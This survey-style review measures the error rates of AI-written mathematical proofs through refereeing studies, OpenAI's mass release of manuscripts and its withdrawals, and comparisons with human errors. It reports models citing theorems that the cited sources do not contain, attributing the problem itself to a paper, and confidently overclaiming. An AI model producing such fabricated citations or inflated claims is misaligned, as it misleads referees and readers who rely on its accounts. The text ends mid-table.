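An audit by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues shows that error labels can also be wrong when a formal proof checker is involved. They wanted step-by-step labels without paying human annotators. A model wrote each proof step in both ordinary language and Lean. If Lean rejected a step, a second model classified the error as a mathematical mistake or a problem only with the Lean code.

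To test the labels, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 read a sample of proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. It then judged individual steps labelled as errors, 30 from each of six categories. In each of the four categories that the researchers later excluded as problems with the Lean version, it considered 23 to 28 of the 30 steps sound. Those categories had covered more than a third of the proofs labelled incorrect.

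The other two categories, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, stayed in the corpus, although the auditor considered 13 of the 30 steps sound in each. The researchers think that most of these were good steps whose Lean versions had failed for technical reasons. Unjustified assumptions are the most common error in the finished corpus, so the counts probably overstate how often the models made them. The size of the overstatement is unclear because, with only 30 steps checked in each category, the share of sound ones could plausibly be from about 27% to 61%. The auditor may also share blind spots with the models that wrote the proofs, since all were Claude models. Even so, the audit found the labels far more reliable for proofs marked correct than for those marked wrong.

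A failure rate normally describes a single draft, but people who publish a machine-written proof may have discarded many drafts. On a set of hard olympiad problems, Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each problem and then compare them in pairs to choose the best. This raised its success rate from 26% to 47%. Selection could also change the kinds of errors that remain, since it favours proofs whose faults the selecting model cannot detect.

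### Marking with a solution to hand

Controlled tests like these measure well how often a model fails on a particular set of problems, and they show reasonably well which errors are common. We learn much less from them about the work of a referee.

The judges of the Open Proof Corpus read proofs roughly 5,600 times in four weeks, an average of about 15 a day per judge. Mathematicians report spending eight to ten hours on a single journal paper. Most of the difference must come from the material. The corpus contains short solutions to problems that contestants can solve in a few hours, and the judges knew that the statements were true and usually had a correct solution for comparison. They could also decline to grade a proof they found too complex or convoluted. This was sensible for building a dataset, but those proofs are the most likely to burden a referee.

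Dekoninck and colleagues found that giving AI judges the official solution made little difference to their accuracy in judging proofs. GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0%. The solution might help a person more in finding errors, particularly by showing in advance which step is hard, but none of these studies measured that.

The larger studies also did not include proofs by people. Without human proofs of the same problems, marked by the same graders under the same rules, the 9% chance of passing a wrong machine proof cannot be compared with the chance of passing a wrong human one. The judges might have missed just as many errors in students' work.

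Grading differs most clearly from refereeing when it comes to the errors that stronger models still make. A grader who is given a model's counterexample to a textbook theorem knows at once that it is wrong and only has to confirm this. A referee doesn't know whether the statement in an open problem is true, so a counterexample to it might be a discovery, and the referee can only find out by working through the argument.

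## Blind refereeing of AI proofs of unpublished research results

First Proof, a project run by four mathematicians, held three rounds of tests in 2026 of how experts referee machine-written proofs. Each round used ten research problems that had come up in mathematicians' own work. The mathematicians had solved them but had not yet published the solutions, so the solutions were very unlikely to be in any model's training data, as such a test requires.

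### February: ten lemmas and no referees

In the first round, the organisers posted ten lemmas online, withheld the human proofs (none longer than five pages), and gave anyone a week to try proving them. Mathematicians discussed the attempts on a message board, but the organisers did not grade them or verify how much help people had given the models.

Reported counts of correct solutions to First Proof's ten lemmas differ widely. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, the organisers tested public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and got confident proofs of all ten lemmas, of which two were correct. Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, puts the total across all entries at six or more. Both counts could be right, since the larger one includes entries that used unreleased models or human help.

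OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) covers an unreleased model's attempts at all ten lemmas, which the company published on 14 February. For some problems, its staff had picked the best of several attempts, and for some they had asked the model to expand a proof after experts commented on it. OpenAI at first believed that its proof for problem 2 was probably correct. By 20 February, after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, it considered that proof wrong and gave five others a high chance of being right.

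Moskowitz reports that the organisers found some submissions nearly impossible to vet. For the next round, they ran the systems themselves and recruited referees.

### June: thirty referees and four verdicts

Nature described the June round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that human proofs could be up to eight pages long and machine proofs up to twelve. Each of the four systems had 24 hours and no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which got a single prompt for each problem. The other three were academic harnesses: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. ProofCouncil had no answer to problem 6 because of a server fault at OpenAI, which left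 39 machine solutions.

The organisers found three expert referees for each problem, 30 in all, and replaced the systems' names with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. Each solution received two or three reports, depending on how intricate the editors thought it was. The referees knew that AI had written every solution, but not which system had written it. They worked together at Harvard for two days and could ask one another to clarify mathematical points, but were told to reach their own judgments. The editors then combined the reports into one verdict per solution.

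Referees chose from four verdicts. "Essentially flawless" meant that any objections were about style. "Minor revisions" meant a few errors that the author could easily correct. "Major revisions" meant a flaw that would take significant work to repair. A referee recommended rejection if the whole strategy could not clearly be saved.

Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors answered that revisions were minor if the referee was confident enough to accept, without seeing it, a repair by a mathematician who knew the area, and major otherwise. This is close to the difference between a recoverable error and a fatal one. The editors added that a correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

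| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

If the first two verdicts count as a pass, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil's score as "six or seven", because some answers fell near the unclear boundary of minor revisions. ProofCouncil scored six by the editors' decisions, and the editors thought it plausible that it would have solved problem 6 as well. Momus's score probably understates what its design can do, since its developers said a software fault corrupted at least four of its calls to the model.

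The verdicts are a reasonable measure of correctness but a poor measure of the referees' effort, because a proof that passed could still be hard to check. One referee rated the UCLA solution to problem 6 essentially flawless on a technical level, but called it "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because the technical arguments were interleaved and unmotivated. On problem 7, the referees agreed that the UCLA solution was correct but not fit to publish, and under the editors' rule it received minor revisions.

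### Meticulous on the easy parts

Abouzaid and colleagues report that referees repeatedly found solutions that handled routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the most difficult steps. At those steps, the claim was often attributed to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain it. Srivastava told Moskowitz that the referees had noticed this unusual "texture", which included plenty of citations for routine steps. Referees therefore can't rely on the amount of detail to decide where to slow down as much as they can in human papers.

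Problem 3, for example, concerns several independent coins that each land heads with probability p. Each coin has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The problem is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, the coins showing heads have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p. With p = 0.4 and three coins of equal weight, the total reaches 0.4 only if two or more coins land heads. That happens with probability 0.352, which is less than 0.4, so p = 0.4 is not one of these values.

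The UCLA harness correctly settled the easy part, every value of p above 1/3. For smaller values it relied on two lemmas that it said followed from published work. Neither lemma seems to be in the cited sources, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of them. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied on a similar pair of lemmas, which are also not in the references it gave. Even a slightly weaker version of its first lemma would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which was an open problem.

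The mathematicians who set the problem had proved the inequality only for p up to 10^−46. They suspected that proving it all the way to 1/3 might be as hard as fully settling a conjecture almost 40 years old. A referee who knew this had good reason to distrust a short proof for the whole range, but nothing in the proof's careful treatment of the easy values suggested an error. Two systems had arrived at much the same argument, but this didn't help the referee judge it, because the UCLA harness also runs on GPT-5.5 Pro. ProofCouncil made a narrower claim, proving the inequality for p = 1/k and for p = 2/k with k at least 6. The second family appeared to be new. All three of its referees recommended minor revisions.

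Some of the errors were easy to catch. Problem 4, set by Larry Guth, was to prove an inequality about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the problem itself, attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, and trivially deduced the answer. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such statement. Momus's solution had two false inequalities on its first page. One referee showed this by enlarging both boxes by a factor c. One side of each inequality then grows as c^4 and the other as c^5, so neither inequality can hold at every size.

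ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's error on problem 5 was subtler. The problem was to determine whether a version of the heat equation with random noise has at most one invariant measure, meaning a probability distribution over states that the equation leaves unchanged. The model's argument depended on a certain property holding from every starting state, but the theorem it cited guarantees this only for almost every starting state. Any exceptions have probability zero under the known invariant measure, but a second invariant measure could be concentrated on them, and the proof had to rule that out.

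The solution called this property the "key point". A reader who looked up the theorem would have found the error only by comparing "every" with "almost every", and the editors wrote that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. ProofCouncil solved the same problem with a different approach. All three referees rated its proof essentially flawless, and the proof established a stronger intermediate result than the human authors had.

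The gap in ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8, a problem in matroid theory (a branch of combinatorics), was an unproved claim that the solution attributed to the literature. One of its citations proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, but found only some ideas for one. They might have spent less time on a false claim, since a counterexample would have settled the question.

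Other failed solutions included an admission that they were incomplete, which saved the referees some of this work. At least five of the 22 solutions that did not pass had one, a much higher share than in the Open Proof Corpus. But three of the five came from Momus, whose developers reported that their software had inserted disclaimers into some outputs when the fault occurred. The clearest admission was in ProofCouncil's solution to problem 4, which cost $951 and made real progress but did not prove the main result.

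### How often the referees disagreed

According to the editors' written summaries, referees disagreed on at least two of the 39 solutions, both by ProofCouncil. On problem 1, one referee rated the solution essentially flawless and the other asked for minor revisions. On problem 8, the referees debated whether the gap called for major revisions or rejection, and the editors rejected the solution. In both cases, the referees agreed on whether the solution should pass. The summaries record a unanimous recommendation for 22 other solutions and do not give a full breakdown for the remaining 15.

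This suggests that experts usually agree on the verdict when they have time to study a proof of this length. The evidence is weaker than it would be for journal referees who never meet, because these referees could discuss the mathematics with one another. Many of the failures were also blatant, including two in which Momus had tried to prove the opposite of the true answer.

Two referees can agree on a verdict and still have found different errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) introduces FirstProofGradingBench, a dataset for testing AI checkers built from the June solutions and referee reports. It pairs 16 of the machine proofs with their problems and marks 24 errors that the experts identified, an average of 1.5 per proof. We can't tell from that average how often one referee missed an error that another found. It is probably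 also lower than the true number of errors per proof, because a referee who has found a fatal error has little reason to keep looking.

### October: separate scores and a penalty for wrong proofs

In the third round, about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, again without knowing which system had written each proof (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). The human proofs could now be up to 12 pages long.

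The round also introduced negative scores, to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restate the rules for correctness in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. Two or three referees scored each solution from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if its average was at least 0.5. A problem without a submission scored zero. If a right proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a proof with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so submitting it raises a system's expected score only if the proof is more likely to be right than wrong.

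| System | Main models | Submitted | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 |

Siege, a harness provided by Anthropic, was the only system to leave problems unanswered. It declined five, so the referees had five fewer proofs to check. Two of the five proofs it submitted fell short of the threshold, compared with one of ProofCouncil's ten, but five proofs are too few to show much about how well Siege screens its own proofs. The penalty had no visible effect on Humanize, which is built on an open-weight model and submitted an answer to every problem. First Proof (2026) reports that all ten of its answers contained major errors.

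ProofCouncil failed on only one problem, which was about geodesic boundaries. GPT-6 Astra alone solved it, so every problem had at least one correct solution. Astra's average score on that problem was 0.67, so at least one referee must have given its solution less than full marks, although the results count it simply as correct.

First Proof says that ProofCouncil and the underlying OpenAI model each answered two more problems correctly than in June. This matches the June verdicts for the OpenAI model, which passed five problems in that round. ProofCouncil passed six in June, so its score rose by three, or by two if it is credited with the problem it lost to the server fault. The two rounds used different problems and scoring methods, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, ProofCouncil failed three of the nine problems it answered in June and one of ten in the later round,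 even though the limit on the length of the human proofs had risen from eight pages to twelve.

Citations also improved, but remained much worse than correctness. In June, the referees found missing or wrong references in nine of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions. In October, they judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's.

Some of the June solutions with bad citations were mathematically correct. Problem 2 was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had settled in a published paper. ProofCouncil's solution followed that paper line by line in places, using the same terms and point labels, but never cited it. The editors wrote that a human submission like this would probably have been rejected immediately. On problem 9, ProofCouncil listed the right references at the end but did not cite them in the text,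 where it called results from recent papers "standard". The proof was harder to check because a referee had to work out which paper was supposed to support each step.

Exposition improved least. In June the referees complained of missing diagrams, undefined terms and long proofs of trivial facts, including in solutions that passed. One UCLA solution explained why (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. In October about a third of ProofCouncil's ten solutions had negative average scores for exposition. At least two of those must have been correct, since only one of the ten was wrong.

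### No human proofs for comparison

Experts also refereed the human proofs, but separately from the machine ones. In June, a single expert, suggested by the person who set the problem, checked each human proof before the test, and the authors revised some of the proofs in response. Referees also reviewed the October problems before the organisers chose them. The organisers did not mix human proofs with machine ones for the same referees to judge blind in either round, so, as in the competition studies, there is no human baseline. Including first drafts by people, some of them with mistakes, would have provided one.

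Some of the referees, like the graders of competition proofs, already knew a correct proof. Several June reports compare a solution with the human one, and one referee of problem 2 had evidently written the paper that the solutions copied. The organisers had also chosen problems with short solutions, so these rounds don't test how well a referee copes with a machine-written paper of 50 or 100 pages.

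Abouzaid and colleagues give the dates of the June grading but not the hours each report took. If thirty referees worked two eight-hour days, they had 480 hours for the 78 to 117 reports needed to give each of 39 solutions two or three reports. An average report would then have taken roughly four to six hours, about half the time mathematicians report for refereeing a journal paper. Many journal papers are far longer than 12 pages, though, so the machine proofs may have taken more time per page. But each referee could save time by reading several solutions to the same problem, and some may have kept working after the meeting, as the grading period ran for three more days.

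The participants' later comments fit the higher end of that range better. Moskowitz writes that some correct solutions were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them, and Abouzaid called the difficulty of checking the solutions one of the round's main findings. Williams, another of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading an AI-generated solution, which First Proof paid its referees to do, is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

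## Errors found after AI proofs of research problems were written or released

First Proof's referees could compare a machine's answer with a human proof of the same result. An open problem has no such proof, so people find an error only if they study the argument closely enough. The number of known errors therefore depends partly on how many people have checked the proofs and which proofs they checked.

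### Aletheia and 700 Erdős problems

In early 2026 Google DeepMind published one of the few counts of both right and wrong AI answers. Its researchers had run Aletheia, an agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model, on 700 problems that a website about Paul Erdős's questions listed as open. Aletheia, as Liu describes it, writes a proof in ordinary language, then checks and revises it.

In *Semi-autonomous mathematics discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used an AI verifier to select answers to Erdős problems that it judged potentially correct, and sent only those to human graders. Of the 200 answers on which the graders reached a clear verdict, they found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of them relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended. The remaining 13 (6.5%) correctly answered the problem he had meant.

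So about four in five of the technically correct answers had settled the wrong question. Suppose, for example, that a problem asks whether every whole number has some property, and people in the field take it to mean every sufficiently large number. An exception at n = 2 settles the question as printed without answering the intended one. Every line of that answer can be right, so a referee who checks only the argument will pass it. Someone who knows why Erdős asked the question will probably object before reading the proof, because the answer is too easy. Whoever wrote the problem down can be partly at fault.

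Most of the 13 good answers were not new. Liu credits Aletheia with solving four open problems autonomously, and most of the others already had solutions in the literature. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open more because they were obscure than because they were difficult. Some of the Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January had also been solved before. Number 397 was a question from the 2012 test used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A proof like that contains no error, but someone has to search the literature to find out that it isn't new.

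These rates cover only answers that had already passed an AI check, and they come from a system that stronger models have long since replaced. The study is still useful because it reports how many problems the researchers tried and how many answers they graded. Later, more impressive releases give much less of this information.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an internal model and credited to the company, with no human authors. OpenAI grouped them into 372 families of results, and the size of the release drew protests. The figures in the table come from Liu, from Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) and from Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

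| Measure | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a released result | 372 |
| Claimed as fully solved | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved in special cases only | 27% of the 372 |
| With a complete Lean certificate | 42% |
| Unverified at release | about half |
| Manuscripts withdrawn in the first days | 3 |
| Manuscripts revised in the first days | 14 |

The model got a releasable result on about 9% of the problems. Leech and colleagues call this insanely impressive, but note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The 9% is of little use for estimating how often the model writes a wrong proof, because on the remaining 3,600 or so problems it may have given up, or it may have written proofs that OpenAI rejected in its own checks. These failures are very different for anyone who has to review the model's work. OpenAI published the prompts and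 a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results.

The percentages correspond to about 234 claimed full solutions and about 156 complete Lean certificates for the 372 problems. Even if every certificate belonged to a full solution, about 78 of the claimed full solutions had no certificate. For those, readers have an informal proof and whatever checking OpenAI did before release.

A Lean certificate shows that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this match for the certified results. The check is easier when the statement uses standard definitions. One of the manuscripts takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, but its formal statement is nine lines long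 and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library, which leaves little room for a mismatch. A theorem about less standard objects may need pages of new definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change the theorem's meaning.

Such a dispute had already arisen in September, over OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof has a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines. Liu reports that critics questioned both whether its formal statement faithfully captures the informal one and who deserved the credit. If a certified proof's formal statement doesn't match the informal one, the problem has been misread, as it was in 50 of Aletheia's answers, and Lean can't detect the error.

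### Errors that sank a result

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in the first manuscript and, with it, a construction that the other two used. One manuscript was about Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional spaces, a test case for the Hodge conjecture, which is a Millennium Prize problem.

A sign error is a plus where there should be a minus, or the reverse. Most are harmless or easy to fix, but some invalidate the proof. Suppose a proof constructs an object, and the construction works only if two quantities A and B add to zero. The author computes B = −A, but the correct value is B = A, so the sum is 2A and the author no longer has any reason to think that the object exists. Correcting the sign does not repair the proof, because the argument depends on the incorrect one. In Kong and colleagues'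 comparison of two models, calculation errors had almost disappeared from the stronger model's failed proofs, so sign errors may now be rare.

The two dependent manuscripts could have contained no errors of their own. A referee assigned only one of them would have found that it used the construction correctly. Finding the problem required reading the manuscript the construction came from. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised that an error had cascaded in this way, and that he suspected people would find more.

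Other manuscripts in the release also depend on one another. The 62-page manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers gives a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the release, neither of which had been confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. A referee must therefore check those two manuscripts too, or approve a proof that is valid only if their results are correct. Four manuscripts cite the result on the zeta function, which is much safer to rely on because it has a Lean certificate.

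The three results may well be true, since withdrawing a proof does not refute its theorem. The sign error invalidates the argument for them and returns them to the status they had on 5 October. For a referee, this is a milder outcome than passing a false theorem.

In a second case, a proof failed twice. Joel Kamnitzer conjectured at the 2022 International Congress of Mathematicians that the Mirković–Vilonen basis and the theta basis coincide. A basis is a set of building blocks for an algebraic object, and mathematicians construct these two by quite different geometric methods. Liu describes an AI-assisted manuscript by Q. Tang on the conjecture. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it. OSVerify, an AI checker in which one agent proposes possible errors and another judges whether each is real, then found a major error.

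GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong with the new version. OSVerify then found another error that again broke the proof. Either the repair had introduced it or the first round of checking had missed it. In both cases, a referee needs to reread the whole argument after a serious repair, not only the changed passage, although this takes more work. First Proof's referees could accept a small fix without seeing it if they would trust a mathematician to make it. That trust is harder to justify when the same model writes both the faulty proof and the repair, and related systems approve both versions.

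### Errors that authors repaired

Most of the errors reported in released AI proofs were less serious. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts at the time of the withdrawals. According to Retraction Watch, the changes were proof repairs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and one correction to an obsolete citation. These changes vary in seriousness, so 14 is not a count of wrong proofs. A corrected statement may mean that the original claimed too much, while a clearer hypothesis may only spell out what specialists would have assumed.

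Including withdrawals, OpenAI had changed 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) within days. This is roughly a lower bound on the share with something wrong, since few people could have read many of them by then. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 quotes an OpenAI spokesperson in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026) as saying that the company corrects errors when it finds them, withdraws a paper if it can't fix the error, and sees this as the same iterative process other research manuscripts go through.

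Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming progress on a central problem in its area. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions all held after revision. Liu, who worked on the study, lists these preprints under the October release and names four of their topics: the Kakeya problem in four dimensions, unit distances in the plane, the trilinear Hilbert transform and quantum geometric Langlands.

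All 11 preprints that Nie and colleagues picked contained a nontrivial mistake. If only half of comparable preprints had one, the chance of this result would be 1 in 2,048. For a random sample, it would be good evidence that at least three quarters of such preprints have one. But Nie and colleagues picked prominent papers, so the inference doesn't extend to the other 711 manuscripts. A "nontrivial" mistake here is more serious than a typo but not fatal to the main theorem. A journal referee who found one would probably ask for a revision. Nie and colleagues say that the corrections were needed to make the statements and proofs right and to avoid confusion in the literature, which suggests that some of the mistakes were in the papers' claims as well as their proofs. Someone who cites a secondary lemma from such a paper could be misled even though its main theorem is true.

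The proof of the Manin constant conjecture better shows how hard an error can be to find. The conjecture says that a certain whole number attached to some elliptic curves, which are given by equations such as y² = x³ − 2, is always 1. It had been open for more than 50 years when Z. Chi, Liu and P. Nie obtained an AI-assisted proof. Twelve rounds of AI checks, which used two Claude models (Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, missed an error in an early draft. Nie and colleagues report that human reviewers missed it too. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found the error and suggested fixes for the three places it affected, and the proof survived.

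All 12 checks missed the error in the draft. If each had even a 20% chance of catching it, and the checks were independent, the chance that all 12 would miss it was only about 7%. So the error was probably very hard for these models to detect, or the checks were not really independent. The second explanation is plausible because the rounds Liu calls independent used three models between them, and a model asked again mostly misses the same errors. But the misses could also be chance, since Liu and his colleagues reported this case because the checks failed. A draft whose error was found by the first check would not have made an interesting case study, and neither would a correct draft that passed all 12.

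The mildest of the errors is in the proof about algebraic groups that GPT-5.5 wrote inside the Rethlas harness. The question, suggested by Brian Conrad, is whether two cocharacters that become conjugate over a bigger field are already conjugate over the original one. Cocharacters are maps from the multiplicative group of a field into a larger algebraic group. The analogous fact in linear algebra is that if a complex change of coordinates turns one real matrix into another, some real change of coordinates does too.

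Mathematicians knew that the answer was yes for two large classes of cases, and Rethlas proved that it is yes in every case. A key step needed Theorem C.2.15 from *Pseudo-reductive Groups*, a book by Conrad, Ofer Gabber and Gopal Prasad. To prevent vague citations, Rethlas must quote the full statement of any outside theorem it uses, which here would have meant reproducing text from a copyrighted book. The agent searched the web for the theorem, found a survey by Conrad and Prasad on Conrad's homepage, and cited Theorem 5.3.2(iv) of the survey instead.

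The survey does contain the cited theorem, and its proof there refers to the theorem in the book. But the survey states only part of the book's theorem and omits the assertion that the AI proof needed. The citation therefore counts as an invented lemma, although the assertion is true and a correct reference for it exists. Replacing the citation repairs the proof. The error resulted from a rule meant to prevent bad citations, and the harness's own verifier evidently did not flag it.

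How long a referee would need to resolve this depends almost entirely on how well they know the subject. Conrad would know the theorem in the book and would fix the reference in a minute. Someone less familiar with the subject would look up the survey, find its statement insufficient, and have to decide whether the step was false, true but unproved, or proved somewhere else. The referees of ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 in First Proof's June round were in a similar position, but they never found a reference that worked.

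### Who chose what to publish and what to check

An error rate calculated from these cases would be misleading, because laboratories and authors chose which proofs to publish, and critics chose which of those to examine.

Choosing which results to publish hides failures. In October, OpenAI published results on 372 of roughly 4,000 problems. When it announced solutions to ten open problems in August, it put the cost of each at under $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted on his blog that it had not said how many problems it had spent that much on without getting a solution. Individual mathematicians also select results. Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, present five results in the theory of Banach spaces (a kind of infinite-dimensional space) whose proofs a language model essentially generated. They decided which outputs to promote, checked the mathematics and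 references, and fixed minor mistakes. They put the original outputs on the project's website so readers can see what they changed, whereas most AI-assisted papers show only the corrected version.

Harnesses discard drafts as well, usually before anyone reads them. Liu describes a problem about matroids on which three runs of Rethlas each produced a draft, and the internal verifier rejected all three. The logs show that the model had confused similar notions, such as K-theory with integer coefficients and K-theory with rational coefficients. A stronger harness later solved the problem. A referee would want to know that the model tended to confuse terms in this subject, but would not learn it from the final paper alone.

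Because of this filtering, published proofs make a model look more reliable than it is. But referees only receive proofs that somebody decided to submit, so for them the relevant figure is the share of wrong proofs after filtering. That share also varies by sender. A laboratory that runs several internal checks, a mathematician who has read every line, and an amateur who pastes in the model's first answer can all use the same model and send out proofs of very different quality.

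Critics' choices of which papers to check can bias the error count in either direction. Prominent results attract more readers, who find errors sooner, so a list of known errors will overrepresent famous theorems. An obscure manuscript among the 722 may contain a fatal error that nobody has had a reason to look for. Most of the detailed cases also come from the people who built OSVerify. Liu co-authored the OSVerify paper and the Manin constant paper, contributed to Rethlas, and says his notes are biased towards his own work. The confirmed mistakes are good evidence that those proofs were flawed, because outside experts or the authors themselves agreed. But they are a poor basis for estimating how often checking a machine proof finds errors, since the case studies don't include the number of papers on which OSVerify found nothing, or of alarms that experts investigated and dismissed.

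Aletheia's study avoids only part of this. An AI verifier chose which answers people would grade, but the researchers reported both the right and wrong answers among those graded. For the October release, experts could referee 50 of the 722 manuscripts, chosen at random, and record fatal errors separately from recoverable ones. If they found no fatal errors, the true share would still plausibly be as high as 6%, or about 43 manuscripts. Mathematicians report spending eight to ten hours refereeing an ordinary journal paper, so checking 50 manuscripts would take at least 400 hours, and much longer if many were as long as the one on the zeta function.

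## How machine errors compare with human errors

People also skip steps, misuse theorems and claim more than they have proved. We need to know how often an error occurs in human proofs before calling it typical of machine-written ones.

### Errors that authors corrected in their own papers

*K2-Horizon* describes MathErrataBench, a test of how well language models find errors in research mathematics. The test is also a catalogue of human mistakes, because its makers started from corrections that authors had made to their own preprints on arXiv, where most mathematicians post papers before journals referee them. It contains 717 errors from the uncorrected versions of 200 preprints. Each error is a claim, definition, algorithm or proof step that is false, ill-defined, incomplete or unsupported for a reason visible in the paper. Typos and omitted routine algebra don't count.

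| Kind of error | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken proof step | 210 | A lemma needs functions and their derivatives to converge, but the results it cites give convergence of the functions only |
| Missing or violated premise | 173 | A proof applies an operator to an input that may lie outside its domain |
| Text claims more than the paper shows | 131 | The text promises faster convergence than the analysis proves |
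| Theorem claims more than its proof shows | 93 | A theorem gives an error of order h^4, but the formula gives h^3 |
| Faulty algorithm | 75 | A simulation lets a quantity go negative that must not |
| Other false assertion | 35 | A formula that holds only in a limit appears as exact at a finite value |

Nearly a third of these errors (224) are statements that go beyond what the paper shows, so overclaiming is a common human fault too. Even an overclaim that looks harmless can mislead readers. In the h^4 example, readers who trust the theorem expect the numerical error to shrink 16-fold when they halve the step size h, but it shrinks only 8-fold.

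People clearly leave steps unjustified too. They also make the milder form of the invented lemma error, citing a result that exists but is too weak. The table's lemma about convergence has this fault, as did ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 5 in First Proof's June round. MathErrataBench doesn't measure how often people cite results that don't exist, because it records mathematical defects and not bad references. It also has no separate category for omitted cases.

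It has none for misread problems either, although these were common among GPT-5.5's failures and Aletheia's answers. This is probably because a paper's author usually chooses the problem. So this difference between human and machine errors may depend more on who sets the task than on who writes the proof.

Only 47 of the 717 errors are serious, meaning that a full repair needs an essentially new argument or a major loss in the result, or that no repair is known. This count probably makes human errors look milder than they are, because an author who can't repair a proof may withdraw the paper or leave it unrevised, so a collection drawn from revised papers will contain mostly repairable errors. Barkallah and colleagues built a similar collection from arXiv papers whose authors mentioned fixing a flawed lemma or theorem. They point out that an author may not know about other errors, or may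 fix some without saying so. Castillo-Ramirez (2026) writes in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* that many mistakes experts know about are never written down.

The mix of errors also depends on the field. Most of the 200 preprints are in numerical analysis, where papers contain many algorithms and convergence rates. A collection from algebra would have a different mix.

Some of the preprints may include machine-written passages, but probably not many do. The printed examples date from 2024 and 2025. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) trained programs to recognise machine-written mathematics. One program flagged only 1.9% of the proofs they sampled from 2025 mathematics papers.

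### False theorems before and after August 2026

MathErrataBench contains only papers with known errors, so it can't be used to estimate what share of human papers are wrong. MathArena's researchers estimated that share in October 2026. They had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of arXiv papers and search for explicit counterexamples, then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, reports the results in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

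| Finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No counterexample | 234 (35.7%) | 83 (60.6%) |
| Edge: the intent is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 183 (27.9%) | 30 (21.9%) |
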